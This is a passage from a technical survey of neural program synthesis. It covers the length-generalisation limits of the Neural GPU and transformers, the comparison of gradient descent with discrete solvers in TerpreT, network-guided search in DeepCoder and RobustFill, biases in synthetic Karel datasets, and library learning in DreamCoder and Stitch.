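The Neural GPU's results came from the best of 729 training runs, which differed in their settings and in the random numbers they started from. Many runs produced networks that worked up to 40 or 200 bits, but usually only a few reached 2,000. *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (Price, Zaremba and Sutskever, 2016) measured how often runs generalised, using 13 tasks with 15 random seeds each. With a larger version of the network, every run fitted the training data, but only 53 per cent generalised to much longer inputs. Fitting the examples was therefore not enough to identify a network that generalised, just as fitting three facts about prime factors was not enough to identify the right program.

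Price and colleagues also found that the successful networks had not fully learned addition. Adding 1 to 0111 in binary makes a carry pass through every place. In random numbers, a carry travels k places with probability 2^−k, so a carry of 20 places occurs about once in a million. Most networks failed on carries longer than that, but tests on random numbers never revealed these failures. Adding long carries to the training data helped with carries of up to 20 places, the length of the training numbers, but not with carries of 30.

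Researchers trained 1,121 networks on decimal addition, varying only the random seed. Of these, 94 per cent failed when a carry ran for between seven and nine digits. Another 5.5 per cent lasted to at least 33 digits, and the best reached 112. The researchers estimated that it would take 200 million attempts to find a network that could handle a carry of 1,000 digits.

Price and colleagues trained neural networks to multiply binary numbers, then base 4, then decimal, which enabled them to multiply random 100-digit decimals almost perfectly. One of these networks multiplied 2 by 2 correctly, but gave a long string of wrong digits when 99 zeros preceded each 2. When single digits were padded this way, one network failed on 38 of the 100 possible pairs.

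*Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning* (2017) reports that an improved Neural GPU learned binary multiplication in 800 training steps instead of 30,000, and that every trained network had an error rate below 1 per cent on inputs 100 times longer. This largely removes the dependence on lucky random seeds. But a network with an error rate that low on random numbers could still fail on every long carry.

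### Showing the steps

In *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, Reed and de Freitas (2015) trained a network on execution traces instead of outputs alone. At each step, the network chooses which subprogram to call next, what arguments to pass and whether to stop. A call stack keeps track of where to return. One of its tasks was bubble sort, which repeatedly sweeps along a list, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. A trace for this task records every call to start a sweep, compare, swap, move the pointers or reset.

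The network was trained on 1,216 traces of sorting lists of up to 20 digits, and it learned to sort lists of up to about 60. On longer lists, its sweeps took the wrong number of steps. An LSTM trained on the same number of input-output examples failed on lists longer than 25. Eight traces were enough for the network to sort lists of 20 almost perfectly, while the LSTM needed more than 250 examples.

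Cai, Shin and Song (2017), in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, suspected that the network was picking up irrelevant features of its training examples, such as their length. Its internal state ran on through a whole sweep, so a longer list put it into states it had never met. They rewrote the traces so that each subprogram did one small step and then called itself to do the rest. The network clears its internal state at every call, so each call is now equally short however long the list. They trained on 100 traces of lists with at most two elements, and tested 30 random lists of each length:

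| Length of list | Original traces | One of three loops made recursive | All three made recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 6.7% | 23% | 100% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 90 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Recursion also made it possible to prove that a network is correct on inputs of any length. A long run is a chain of short calls, and only a finite number of situations can arise within each call. Cai and colleagues ran the network on inputs that produce every such situation and compared each step with the correct program's. If all the steps match, the network is correct however long the chain is. They proved this for addition, quicksort, topological sort (putting tasks in an order that respects their dependencies) and a variant of bubble sort. It was the first guarantee of perfect generalisation for a neural program.

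This approach required a correct program from the start. Writing recursive traces for sorting takes a recursive program that already sorts, and the proof uses the correct program again as a reference. In quicksort, the network did not compare numbers itself, because its input already included whether one was at most as large as the other. It learned the order of steps in the existing program. Someone with only a few input-output examples could supply neither the traces nor the reference program.

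Later work has needed less help. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2025) trained a small model that moves around a grid, reading and writing one symbol at a time. The model saw what a teacher program wrote and where the teacher moved, but not the teacher's internal state. From 20 traces of binary additions with at most three digits, it learned to add numbers of 3,850 digits without an error. After training on numbers of at most five digits, it multiplied binary numbers of 600 digits and decimal numbers of 180. Computer memory limited the length of the tests, which included numbers made of one repeated digit, the kind of structured input on which the Neural GPU had failed. But the researchers gave the model exactly as many internal dimensions as the teacher had states, which is a large hint about the program.

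### Gradient descent against discrete search

Gradient descent can also produce source code. Suppose one slot in a program can hold "add", "subtract" or "compare". A differentiable interpreter gives each option a probability, runs all three, and averages the results, weighted by those probabilities. Training shifts the probabilities until one option in each slot has a probability close to 1, and those options form a program that people can read.

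*TerpreT* (Gaunt, Kushman and colleagues, 2016) compared this method with older ones. TerpreT is a language for describing a synthesis problem once and then passing it to different solvers. The comparison used gradient descent and three discrete solvers, which were integer linear programming, the constraint solver Z3, and Sketch, the hole-filling system from 2006. Each discrete solver got one attempt of up to four hours on each of 12 tasks, while gradient descent got up to 2,400 runs per task with varied settings.

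| Task | Gradient descent: runs that succeeded | Z3 | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing machine that flips every bit | 51% | 0.7 s | 3.1 s |
| Turing machine that subtracts 1 in binary | 2% | 1.6 s | 3.3 s |
| Circuit that adds three bits | none | 1.9 s | 3.5 s |
| Assembly program that fetches an array element | 16% | 10.5 s | 3.8 s |
| Assembly program that subtracts 1 from each array element | none | none in 4 hours | 69 s |
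| Assembly program that fetches an element of a linked list | none | none in 4 hours | 17 s |

Sketch solved all 12 tasks, Z3 and integer programming solved eight each, and gradient descent solved six in at least one run. When trained five times longer on the three-bit adder, gradient descent succeeded in three of 2,400 runs.

The team explained the failures with a simple problem. K bits are arranged in a ring, the first is fixed at 0, and every bit must equal its neighbours, so all of them must be 0. A discrete solver can deduce the second bit from the first, the third from the second, and so on. Gradient descent gives each bit a probability of being 1 and adjusts all of the probabilities together. From a random start, one stretch of the ring may settle on 0 and another on 1, with an undecided bit at each boundary.

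Let μ be the probability that a boundary bit is 1. The mismatch with its neighbour at 0 adds −log(1 − μ) to the error, and the mismatch with its neighbour at 1 adds −log μ. The sum is smallest at μ = 0.5, so moving the boundary either way increases the error. The 1s behind the boundary match one another, so the gradient doesn't push them towards 0 either. Escaping this local minimum requires flipping the whole stretch of 1s at once, which gradient descent doesn't do because it follows the local slope of the error.

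A ring of K bits has at least 2^((K−1)/2) such traps, or more than 46,000 for 32 bits. Plain gradient descent solved the ring in every run with 4 bits, 53 per cent of runs with 8, 14 per cent with 16 and none with 32. Careful tuning solved some of the longer rings, but no method tried worked for 128 bits.

A blend of half "add" and half "subtract" may have a low error without being close to any working program. Genetic programming has a similar problem when a program scores well but small changes don't lead from it to a correct one. Gaunt and colleagues still saw uses for the gradient method, because it can be part of a larger system trained as a whole. DeepCoder, published the following year, instead used a network to guide a discrete search.

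### A language the network invents

*Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues, April 2026) returned to searching for programs by gradient descent, but had the network learn its own programming language. Its Neural Language Interpreter has two parts. The first turns the examples into a sequence of tokens, which initially have no meaning. The second applies the tokens to the input one at a time, and training on input-output pairs gives them meanings. Early in training, each step uses a weighted mix of tokens, and the weight gradually shifts almost entirely to one token.

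Given a new task, the system improves its first proposal by gradient descent on that task's examples, from many starting points in parallel. The main tests used lists of 20 elements:

| Trained on | Tested on | Other neural methods | Interpreter without search | Interpreter with gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting a list by 1 to 5 places | Shifts of 6 to 10 | 0–3% | 0% | 99% |
| Shifts of 7 to 9 | Shifts of 1 to 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
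| Single operations | Two operations combined | 13–29% | 17% | 91% |

In the first test, the network had learned to use token 231 to shift by one place and token 476 to shift by two. To shift by eight, which was new to it, it used 231 four times and 476 twice. Removing either the step-by-step execution or the discrete tokens reduced accuracy on new kinds of task from 97 per cent to between 1 and 5 per cent.

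The interpreter therefore avoids some of TerpreT's traps by learning a language together with a good starting point for the search. On tasks from DeepCoder's language, it was competitive with systems trained on the correct programs. But it cannot branch on a condition, and its operations take no parameters, so "add 3" and "add 4" need separate tokens. The search also takes a lot of computation. Shifting a short, clean list is a toy problem by any of the earlier criteria, although nobody designed the language by hand. The resulting program is only partly explicit, because one can read the sequence of tokens, but what each token does remains in the weights.

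### Transformers that sort and add

Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, also struggle with inputs longer than those they were trained on. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), a transformer trained only on reversed-digit addition failed on longer numbers. It did better when it was also trained on related tasks with longer inputs, but the results varied with the random seed.

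Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained small two-layer transformers with different random seeds to sort 16 different whole numbers. The networks reached 100 per cent accuracy at that length, but only 26 per cent of runs produced a network that could also sort much longer lists. Those networks used both of their attention layers, which look up relevant items in the input, while the others used only one. Raising the starting size of the second layer's weights from 0.01 to 0.013 made every run learn the two-layer method, while raising the first layer's to 0.012 prevented any run from learning it.

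The networks that use one layer fail on consecutive numbers such as 41, 42, 43, even in short lists. Few random lists of 16 contain many numbers that close together, so training rarely penalises this weakness. Longer lists drawn from the same range are more crowded, and the networks fail on them. The Neural GPU's carry problem is similar. For finding the smallest number in a list, however, networks that relied on one layer generalised better than those that used both.

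Theory does not yet predict which tasks transformers will learn. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared seven theories of what transformers can do against the results of trained networks, and none matched. Predictions that a task was hard were much more reliable than predictions that it was easy, because predictions of easiness often rest on hand-constructed weights that training may never find. Small transformers could not fit even the training data for parity, the task of telling whether a string has an odd number of 1s. How a network encoded the positions of its inputs strongly affected whether it generalised to longer inputs, and different tasks needed different encodings.

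Networks that repeat the same layer, as the Neural GPU does, have done better. In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026), tiny networks trained on shallow logic and arithmetic expressions solved all 100 random test problems at every depth tried. That is strong evidence, but a test of 100 problems could miss an error rate of 2 or 3 per cent, or a rare kind of expression that always fails. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) reports a more modest test of repeated layers, with training on lengths below 20 and testing on lengths from 20 to 60.

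### Weights or code

Price and colleagues give the main argument for implicit programs, which is that neural networks cope with imprecise data, such as images and text, that source code handles badly. Noise alone is not enough reason to prefer implicit programs, because the system of Devlin and colleagues wrote explicit programs and still tolerated typing errors.

Perception is a better argument for learning algorithms inside neural networks. Reed and de Freitas also trained their network to turn a picture of a car to a standard viewpoint, using only the pixels and the target angle. It succeeded on 85 per cent of cars it had not seen. Nobody knows a short program that recognises a car's angle from raw pixels, so a search for one would probably fail. But 85 per cent is the accuracy of a good statistical model rather than a correct program, and Cai and colleagues' proof method does not extend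 to images, because there are too many possible inputs to check.

For arithmetic or sorting, the case for code is much stronger. A reader can see from the code why the factorisation program in the first section handles 9 and 30 for the same reason that it handles 12. With a Neural GPU, the only way to find the flaw was to guess which inputs might cause trouble and try them. Implicit programs also tend to need more training data. Kaiser and Sutskever used 200,000 examples to teach one operation, though 2,000 were enough for binary addition up to 200 bits, while a spreadsheet user gives two. However, networks that train on many tasks beforehand, such as the Neural Language Interpreter, need only a few examples of a new one, and researchers have also trained small networks on single ARC puzzles.

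Researchers no longer use the approach of 2014 to 2017 to get programs from examples. Its tasks and difficulties remain in research on transformers, where researchers now use addition and sorting mainly to find out what networks learn. Some problems can use both a program learned inside a network and one written as code. For example, a network can read the angle of a car, and a few lines of code can calculate how far to turn it.

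## Neural networks that guide the search

When Gaunt and colleagues compared gradient descent with discrete solvers, the solvers did better. Three of the researchers then worked with two others to combine the approaches. In their system, a neural network estimates from the examples which parts of the language the answer is likely to use. A search then builds programs from the most likely parts first, runs them on the examples and returns one that fits. A wrong estimate slows the search, but the search still rejects every program that contradicts the examples. The network also applies what it learned on earlier tasks to new ones, whereas the solvers started each problem from scratch.

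### DeepCoder

In *DeepCoder* (2016), Balog, Gaunt and colleagues designed a small language for programs that work on lists of integers. A program is a sequence of function calls, and each call can use the inputs and any earlier result. The language has 15 functions, such as sort, reverse, sum and "take the first n". Five of them apply a small operation, such as "multiply by 4" or "is negative", chosen from a set of 19. Programs cannot contain explicit loops or branches, though functions such as sort use them internally.

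One four-step program keeps the negative numbers in a list, multiplies them by 4, sorts them and reverses the result. It turns [−17, −3, 4, 11, 0, −5, −9, 13, 6, 6, −8, 11] into [−12, −20, −32, −36, −68]. A reader can infer much of the program from this example, because the output numbers are all negative, divisible by 4 and in decreasing order, and each is 4 times a number in the input.

To teach a network to use such clues, the team needed far more tasks than people had written, so a computer made them:

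1. List the programs of a given length. Discard any that has a useless step or seems to do the same as a shorter program.
2. Work backwards to find which inputs keep every output within a fixed range. If the last step multiplies by 4 and results must lie between −256 and 255, the numbers entering it must lie between −64 and 63. Discard the program if no input qualifies.
3. Draw random inputs from the permitted range and run the program to get the outputs.
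4. Note which of the 34 functions and operations the program contains. These 34 yes-or-no facts are the attributes that the network learns to predict from the examples.

The trained network gives each of the 34 functions a probability, which a search can use in two ways. A depth-first search, which follows one partial program to the end before trying another, tries the most likely function first at every step. A "sort and add" search begins with only the few most likely functions and, whenever it fails, adds the next most likely and starts again. Balog and colleagues assume for simplicity that trying all programs of T steps with C functions takes time proportional to C^T. If a five-step program needs only functions from the network's top ten, the search has 10⁵ combinations to try instead of 34⁵, or 454 times fewer. Restarting after each added function reduces the improvement to a factor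 of about 200.

They tested three-step programs first, on 500 tasks with five examples each. The comparison used the same searches, but with each function's overall frequency in place of the network's predictions. The times below are the limits per task that a search needed to solve a given share of the tasks:

| Search | 20% of tasks: without and with the network | 40% of tasks: without and with the network |
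|---|---|---|
| Depth-first | 41 ms, 2.7 ms (15 times faster) | 126 ms, 33 ms (4 times) |
| Sort and add | 80 ms, 1.3 ms (62 times) | 335 ms, 6.1 ms (55 times) |
| λ², a solver that also uses deduction | 18.9 s, 0.23 s (80 times) | 49.6 s, 0.52 s (95 times) |
| Sketch | over 1,000 s, 2.1 s (over 467 times) | over 1,000 s, 455 s (over 2 times) |

There are only about two million three-step programs, and the team's depth-first search tried three million programs a second, so the network mostly saved milliseconds. There are about ten billion five-step programs, which would take that search nearly an hour. A network trained only on four-step programs still produced large speed-ups on these. Across all its experiments, the team reported speed-ups of between ten and a thousand times.

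Each extra step in a program multiplies the number of possible programs by about 70, so even a thousandfold speed-up only lets the search reach programs less than two steps longer. DeepCoder found programs that could solve the simplest problems on programming-competition websites, such as adding up the k lowest prices in a list. Balog and colleagues acknowledged that it could not solve most competition problems. They also noted that their examples, with numbers as large as 256, were probably more informative than the ones people give.

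### Writing the whole program

The team had also tried a network that wrote the program itself, but it matched the other methods only on programs of one or two steps. A year later, Devlin and colleagues made this approach work for text with RobustFill. The system reads the examples character by character and writes a program one token at a time, where a token is a function name or a setting. It runs one copy of the writing network for each example. Before writing each token, it merges the copies by taking the largest value at each position, so it can take any number of examples, and their order does not affect the result.

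Beam search uses the network's predictions to extend many partial programs at once, keeping only the most probable, up to a limit called the beam size. RobustFill runs the finished programs on the examples and returns the most probable one that fits. Its language has about 30 million single expressions and nearly a quadrillion programs that join two of them. With a beam of 1,000, RobustFill solved 92 per cent of the 205 real spreadsheet tasks. An earlier neural system by Emilio Parisotto and colleagues solved 34 per cent with the same beam.

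Some of that improvement came from RobustFill's language, which had an extra operation for extracting text between two patterns. About a fifth of the tasks required this operation. The network was also better because it could look back at individual characters of the examples while writing a program. Even the simplest version in the study, which could not do this, solved 56 per cent of the tasks.

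Running the programs also improved accuracy. With a beam of 1, the system wrote a program that fitted the examples only about half the time. A similar network that predicted outputs directly did about as well as a program-writing network with a beam of 1. With a beam of 100, the program-writing network got all six held-out outputs right on 81 per cent of tasks, against 53 per cent for direct prediction. Direct prediction gained nothing from a larger beam because it had no program to run.

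### Why typing errors matter so much

On clean examples, Flash Fill and RobustFill both scored 92 per cent, although Flash Fill's developers had built it using that same set of tasks. When the examples contained typing errors, Flash Fill fell to 6 per cent because it requires programs to fit the examples exactly, while RobustFill scored 80 per cent.

Suppose a user enters "john Smith" as an input and mistypes its output as "Smith, Jhn". The intended program returns "Smith, John", so the typo rules it out, and adding more examples cannot reverse this.

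Devlin and colleagues made two changes to handle typing errors in the examples. They inserted, deleted and replaced random characters in the training examples, so the network learned to write a sensible program despite such errors. They also stopped requiring an exact fit, and chose the candidate program whose outputs differed from the examples by the fewest characters. In their illustration, the user types four names and makes mistakes in two, "Jhn" and "LEe". The intended program's output is one character off on each of those and exactly right on the others, so the program can still be chosen. Each additional wrong character lowered RobustFill's accuracy by only about two percentage points.

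Any system that proposes whole programs could use the second change. Flash Fill cannot adopt it easily, because it works backwards from the output to derive its programs, and a misspelt output leads it to the wrong pieces. But the test somewhat favoured RobustFill, because its training and test examples contained the same sort of random changes. People's real typing errors may follow different patterns.

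### Karel, and running unfinished programs

Text programs of this kind have no loops. To test something harder, researchers turned to Karel, a language for teaching beginners whose programs steer a robot around a grid with walls and markers. Karel has loops and conditions but no variables. For *Leveraging Grammar and Reinforcement Learning for Neural Program Synthesis* (2018), Bunel, Hausknecht and colleagues generated more than a million random Karel programs, each with six pairs of grids showing the world before and after the program ran. The network wrote a program from five of the pairs, and the sixth was used to test it.

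Training a network to copy the original program penalises it for writing a different program that is also right. For example, one Karel program repeats "put down a marker, move, turn left" four times, and another repeats these steps as long as the robot's square has no marker. Both stop after four rounds, because the robot is then back at the first marker it put down. Bunel and colleagues therefore continued the training with reinforcement learning, which rewarded any program that got all six input-output pairs right. Accuracy rose from 71.9 to 77.1 per cent, while the share of answers identical to the original program fell from 40 to 32 per cent.

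A network that writes a long program must also keep track of what the robot has done so far. A computer can work that out exactly by running the unfinished program. *Representing Partial Programs with Blended Abstract Semantics* (2020) defines execution-guided synthesis as running partial programs and representing them by the values they return. If the program so far has moved the robot three squares, the network gets the new grid and needs to find only the remaining steps. Chen, Liu and Song (2019), in *Execution-Guided Neural Program Synthesis*, report that their techniques raised accuracy on Karel from around 77 per cent to more than 90. RobustFill had used a simpler version, dropping any partial program whose output did not match the start of the desired output. This raised accuracy by about five percentage points, but the researchers had to turn it off for examples with typos.

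Execution guidance needs a language in which a partial program can run, and a partial C program usually will not compile. Chen, Song and Tian (2021), in *Latent Execution for Neural Program Synthesis*, trained a second network to estimate the effect of the code written so far. On Karel this reached 83.7 per cent, against 86.0 for execution guidance with a real interpreter in their comparison. On short C programs it reached 55.2 per cent, against 37.6 for RobustFill's design. The C programs also only added and subtracted, and every number in the examples lay between −4 and 4. In *Synthesize, Execute and Debug*, Gupta, Christensen and colleagues also ran the finished program and trained a network to repair it.

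### The trouble with random programs

All these systems learned from programs that a computer had sampled at random. Devlin and colleagues gave the usual justification, that a network trained this way learns what the functions do rather than the peculiarities of the data. Shin, Kant and colleagues (2019) tested that assumption on Karel in *Synthetic Datasets for Neural Program Synthesis*. They retrained the network of Bunel and colleagues, scored 73.5 per cent with it on the usual test, and then changed the test. In one experiment they kept the programs and sampled new grids, spreading the sizes and the numbers of walls and markers more evenly. In others they kept the grids similar and changed the programs.

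Suh and Timen (2020), in *Creating Synthetic Datasets via Evolution for Neural Program Synthesis*, did the same for DeepCoder's language, using a later network-guided search called PCCoder. They changed only how they sampled the numbers in the examples.

| Test | Usual accuracy | Accuracy after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Karel, same programs on more varied grids | 73.5% | 27.9% |
| Karel, programs with a loop inside a loop | 73.5% | 0.6% |
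| Karel, programs of a single instruction | 99.2% on loop-free programs in the usual test | 16% |
| Karel, 36 exercises written for students | 73.5% | 11% |
| List language, five steps, numbers from 1 to 10 | 94.6% | 60.4% |
| List language, five steps, another random recipe that favours small numbers | 94.6% | 18.8% |
| List language, five steps, the hardest recipe found | 94.6% | 6% |

The single-instruction result is the strangest, because Karel has only five instructions and a search could solve any such task in at most five attempts. It is explained by the training data, which excluded programs with fewer than two instructions or without a "move". Nested loops were included but rare. The network had learned which programs the data contained, as well as what Karel's instructions do.

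The fall is better established than its size. Shin and colleagues also made 12 narrow sets of grids, on which the original network averaged 10.7 per cent. When Suh and Timen recreated those sets, they got 29.6 per cent and could not fully explain the difference. The student exercises were also harder because many came with a single example, while the network had always trained on five. When it was trained with a varying number of examples, it solved 12 of the 36 exercises instead of four.

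Both teams found partial remedies. Shin and colleagues filtered the random grids until features such as the share of squares with markers were evenly spread. The retrained network scored between 57 and 80 per cent on grids where the original had scored as little as 0.04 per cent. Suh and Timen used an evolutionary search to find kinds of example on which the network failed, added them to the training data and repeated the process. Their list network then solved 89 per cent of the tasks on which it had managed 18.8 per cent, and 81 per cent of the hardest ones that a new search could find. On Karel, both remedies lowered scores on the original test by more than ten points. They also require a person to choose which features of the data to vary.

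Every version of the list network had trouble with numbers from 1 to 10. Suh and Timen noticed that people tend to use small positive numbers when they write examples, and participants in a later study by Hocquette and colleagues did the same. The network's intended users therefore tend to give it the least informative examples.

Random programs are also poor models of what people want. Chen, Song and Tian found that programs without loops or conditions could solve nearly half of the Karel tasks, even though many of the original programs contained them. When they replaced the originals with the shorter programs their network had found and trained again, execution-guided accuracy rose from 86.0 to 89.3 per cent.

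RobustFill is the main exception, since it trained on random text programs and still solved 92 per cent of real tasks. The earlier system of Parisotto and colleagues solved 97 per cent of random tasks and, by their own count, 38 per cent of real ones. A better network and a richer language evidently closed most of that gap. Training on random programs may also carry over to real tasks more easily in text editing, because the output usually shows which pieces of the input the program copied, whatever text a user types.

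### Language models as guides

Researchers continued to use the same small languages for years. *Improved Tree Search for Automatic Program Synthesis* (2023) used DeepCoder's language and Karel, and improved the guidance by giving the network the commands already in the program as input. DreamCoder trained a similar network for a language that grows as the system solves tasks. But each new language needed its own training data.

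A language model has already learned from a great deal of code that people wrote. Barke, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues (2024), in *HYSYNTH*, used one to guide a bottom-up search, which builds small expressions before it knows where they will go. That order rules out asking the model at every step, since a language model predicts each token from everything to its left. They extracted a simpler guide from it in three steps:

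1. Show the model the language's grammar and the examples, and ask for 100 programs.
2. Count how often each rule of the grammar appears in the answers, including answers with syntax errors. Add 1 to each count so that no rule becomes impossible, and turn the counts into probabilities.
3. Give each rule a cost equal to the negative logarithm of its probability, rounded up. Search through programs in order of total cost.

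One puzzle required painting each grey object in the colour of its single-pixel neighbour. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, got it wrong in its first ten attempts, but nearly all of them used the operations for finding a neighbour, reading a colour and changing a colour. The search therefore tried those operations early. It found the answer after trying about 220,000 programs instead of 450,000, in one minute instead of four and a half.

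On 299 tasks involving grid puzzles, text and the machine-learning library TensorFlow, the guided search solved 58 per cent within ten minutes each. The same search without guidance solved 40 per cent, and GPT-4o's own programs solved 2 per cent. GPT-4o solved no text tasks itself, but its guidance let the search solve five times as many of them as it did unguided. Guidance from as few as ten samples worked almost as well as guidance from 100. The model's attempts also supplied the constants for the TensorFlow programs, which users of the earlier search tool had to provide by hand.

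This kind of guidance requires someone to write a search program for each language, and if the model's attempts are full of irrelevant operations, the guided search can be slower than an unguided one. Barke and colleagues also acknowledge that the models may have seen the test tasks in training, though this would also have helped the model working alone.

The 2 per cent is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. GPT-4o is several generations old, it had to write in languages that hardly appear in its training data, and it could not run its programs and correct them. Guided search probably keeps its clearest advantage where the answer must be in a specialised language and must be produced quickly and with little computation. RobustFill took about 0.3 seconds per task on a single graphics processor with a beam of 100. The small language and its search are much harder to justify where the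 answer can be in Python. Chan and Cotterell's method has no hand-built language, but like RobustFill it uses a model to propose programs and a computer to test them.

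## Unsupervised program learning: building libraries and explaining raw data

In most of the systems so far, researchers chose the operations that programs could use, and many of the neural guides learned from randomly sampled programs. Unsupervised program learning does without some of this help. The system gets data, such as a few drawings or a table of verb forms, without correct programs and sometimes without input-output pairs. It looks for programs that give a short description of the data.

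Ellis, Solar-Lezama and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Unsupervised Learning by Program Synthesis*, define the task exactly. They treat each observation xᵢ as the output of an unknown program f on an unknown input Iᵢ, perhaps with some noise. The system looks for the program and the inputs that together minimise

−log P(f) + Σ [ −log P(xᵢ | f(Iᵢ)) − log P(Iᵢ) ]

This is Rissanen's description length (the length of the program plus the number of bits needed to correct its errors) plus the length of each unknown input.

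Writing out the four forms of 100 regular verbs, such as walk, walks, walked and walking, takes 2,600 letters if the stems average five letters. A program that adds nothing, -s, -ed and -ing to its input needs only the 100 stems, or 500 letters, plus a line of code. A system that looks for the shortest total can therefore find the stems without being told what a stem is.

Researchers have applied this idea to two kinds of problem. In library learning, the system works on many related tasks, usually given as input-output examples, and looks for reusable functions that make all the solutions shorter. In explaining raw data, it looks for a program that could have produced a handful of images or words.

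### DreamCoder's cycle

The best-known library learner is the subject of *DreamCoder* (2020), by Ellis, Wong and colleagues. It developed from their EC² algorithm of 2018, which had already combined a growing library with a neural network that guides the search. DreamCoder repeats a cycle of three phases, named after waking and two kinds of sleep:

1. **Waking.** For each task, try programs in the order of probability that the network gives them after reading the examples, until time runs out. Keep up to five programs that solve the task, preferring those that are short in the current language.
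2. **Abstraction.** Look for fragments that the solutions share. Add the function that most reduces the combined length of the library and the rewritten solutions, and repeat until no new function reduces it.
3. **Dreaming.** Train the network to predict solutions from examples. Half of the training tasks are "replays" of tasks solved while waking. The other half are "fantasies", for which the system assembles a random program from the library, runs it to create a task, and searches for the best solution to that task.

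The fantasies are necessary because DreamCoder usually has only 100 to 200 real tasks, too few to train a network. Random programs had been poor training data for the networks trained on Karel, but DreamCoder samples its random programs from its library, so they change as the library grows. When it learned to draw with a simulated pen, its early fantasies were mostly line segments. After 20 cycles, they combined routines it had learned from real drawings.

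The library and the network speed up the search in different ways. A library function replaces several calls with one, which makes programs shorter but adds an option at every step. The network, like DeepCoder's, assigns a low probability to most of the options.

### How a shared fragment pays for itself

Suppose a language has five operators and the terminals x, y and 3, and that the system has found these three solutions:

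- 3 + (x − y) × y
- x × (3 + y × y)
- (3 + x × x) − y

All three contain the pattern 3 + a × b. If the system defines f(a, b) as 3 + a × b, the solutions become f(x − y, y), x × f(y, y) and f(x, x) − y. If each operator, function name and terminal counts as one symbol, every solution shrinks from seven symbols to five, which saves six in all. The definition of f takes five, so f is worth adding, but it shortens the total by only one symbol. With two of these solutions, adding f would make the total one symbol longer.

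Suppose a later task needs 3 + (3 + x × y) × (3 + y × y), which has six operators. With f, the program is f(f(x, y), f(y, y)), which has three. At a million expressions a second, trying every program of the required size takes less than a tenth of a second instead of 75 minutes. Adding f, like adding any operator, makes programs that don't use it harder to find. A human designer has to guess which operators are worth adding despite this, whereas a library learner has some evidence from the tasks it has solved.

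Shared fragments are often harder to see. DreamCoder solved two list tasks, "double every element" and "subtract 1 from every element", by writing a recursive loop for each. One loop contains "first element + first element" and the other "first element − 1". If the system rewrites these as "apply z + z to the first element" and "apply z − 1 to the first element", the loops differ only in the function they apply. The shared loop can then go into the library as map, a function that takes another function as input.

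Each of these short programs has about 10¹⁴ equivalent versions, and listing them all would take centuries. DreamCoder stores them in a structure with about a million nodes, which takes minutes to build. The structure is partly based on the version spaces that Lau and colleagues used in SMARTedit. To keep it manageable, DreamCoder considers only rewritings within three steps of the original.

### What DreamCoder learned

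Ellis and colleagues tested the system in eight domains. The table gives six of them:

| Domain | Tasks | Main starting operations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of numbers | 218, half held out | general list functions such as map and fold | about 20 new functions, most held-out tasks solved |
| Editing text | 128 for training, 108 from a 2017 competition | the same | 3.7% solved before learning, 79.6% after |
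| Drawing with a pen | 160 images, half held out | pen movements, loops, arithmetic on angles and distances | nearly 100% of held-out tasks |
| Building block towers | 107, half held out | movements of a simulated hand, loops | nearly 100% of held-out tasks |
| Physical laws and identities | 60 | list functions and arithmetic | 93% learned |
| Introductory list programming | 20 | basic Lisp operations of 1959, recursion | all 20 learned |

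In the list domain, DreamCoder built new functions from ones it had already learned. It learned to filter a list, used filtering to find the largest element, used that to find the nth largest, and finally sorted lists by taking the nth largest for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The sorting program has five function calls and took less than ten minutes to find. In the starting language it would have 32 calls, and DreamCoder's developers estimate that brute-force search would need more than 10⁷² years to find it.

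On the text tasks, DreamCoder solved 84.3 per cent and the best system in the 2017 competition solved 82.4 per cent, both with an hour and eight processors for each task. The competition supplied a different hand-made set of operations for each problem, while DreamCoder used one library for all of them. Specialised systems such as Flash Fill already solved nearly all problems of this kind, so DreamCoder's advance was that its designers had to supply less.

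For the physical laws, DreamCoder built operations on vectors and then a general inverse-square pattern, which it used for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force. This is a smaller achievement than discovering the laws, because someone had already chosen which quantities to relate and the examples were numbers that obeyed each equation.

To test which parts of the system mattered, the team removed the network or the ability to form new functions. They also compared DreamCoder with a network of RobustFill's design and with plain enumeration, which had 24 hours per task and tried up to 400 million programs. DreamCoder solved the most held-out tasks in every domain, and no alternative solved more than 60 per cent in drawing or tower building. Scores were also higher when libraries had more layers of functions, with a correlation of 0.79. This correlation is weaker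 evidence than the comparisons, because a system that solves more tasks also has more solutions to build layers from.

Training usually took about a day on 20 to 100 processors. The introductory list tasks, which started from the fewest operations, took five days on 64 processors, which is almost a year of processor time for 20 beginner exercises.

### Stitch and LILO

DreamCoder's method of rewriting programs becomes too slow and needs too much memory when the programs are long. *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2022) presents Stitch, which builds the new function directly. Stitch starts with an unfinished pattern such as "3 + something", finds every place in the solutions that matches, and fills in the blank step by step. Filling in a blank never adds matches. In the three solutions above, the code that matches "3 + something" has 17 symbols in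 total, so no function built from this pattern can save more than 17. If Stitch already has a function that saves more than a pattern could, it drops that pattern and everything that would grow from it.

In five of DreamCoder's domains, Stitch was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder's algorithm and used about a hundredth of the memory. Its libraries shortened the programs at least as much as DreamCoder's, except in some of the list tests. Stitch compares code as written, so by itself it cannot find functions such as map. After one round of rewriting, it learned many of these, still using less than 2 per cent of DreamCoder's computing time. It also took about a minute or less to compress collections of 250 drawing or building programs, with average lengths from 76 to 189 symbols, which DreamCoder's algorithm could not finish. But people had supplied those programs, and Stitch does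 not speed up the search for solutions.

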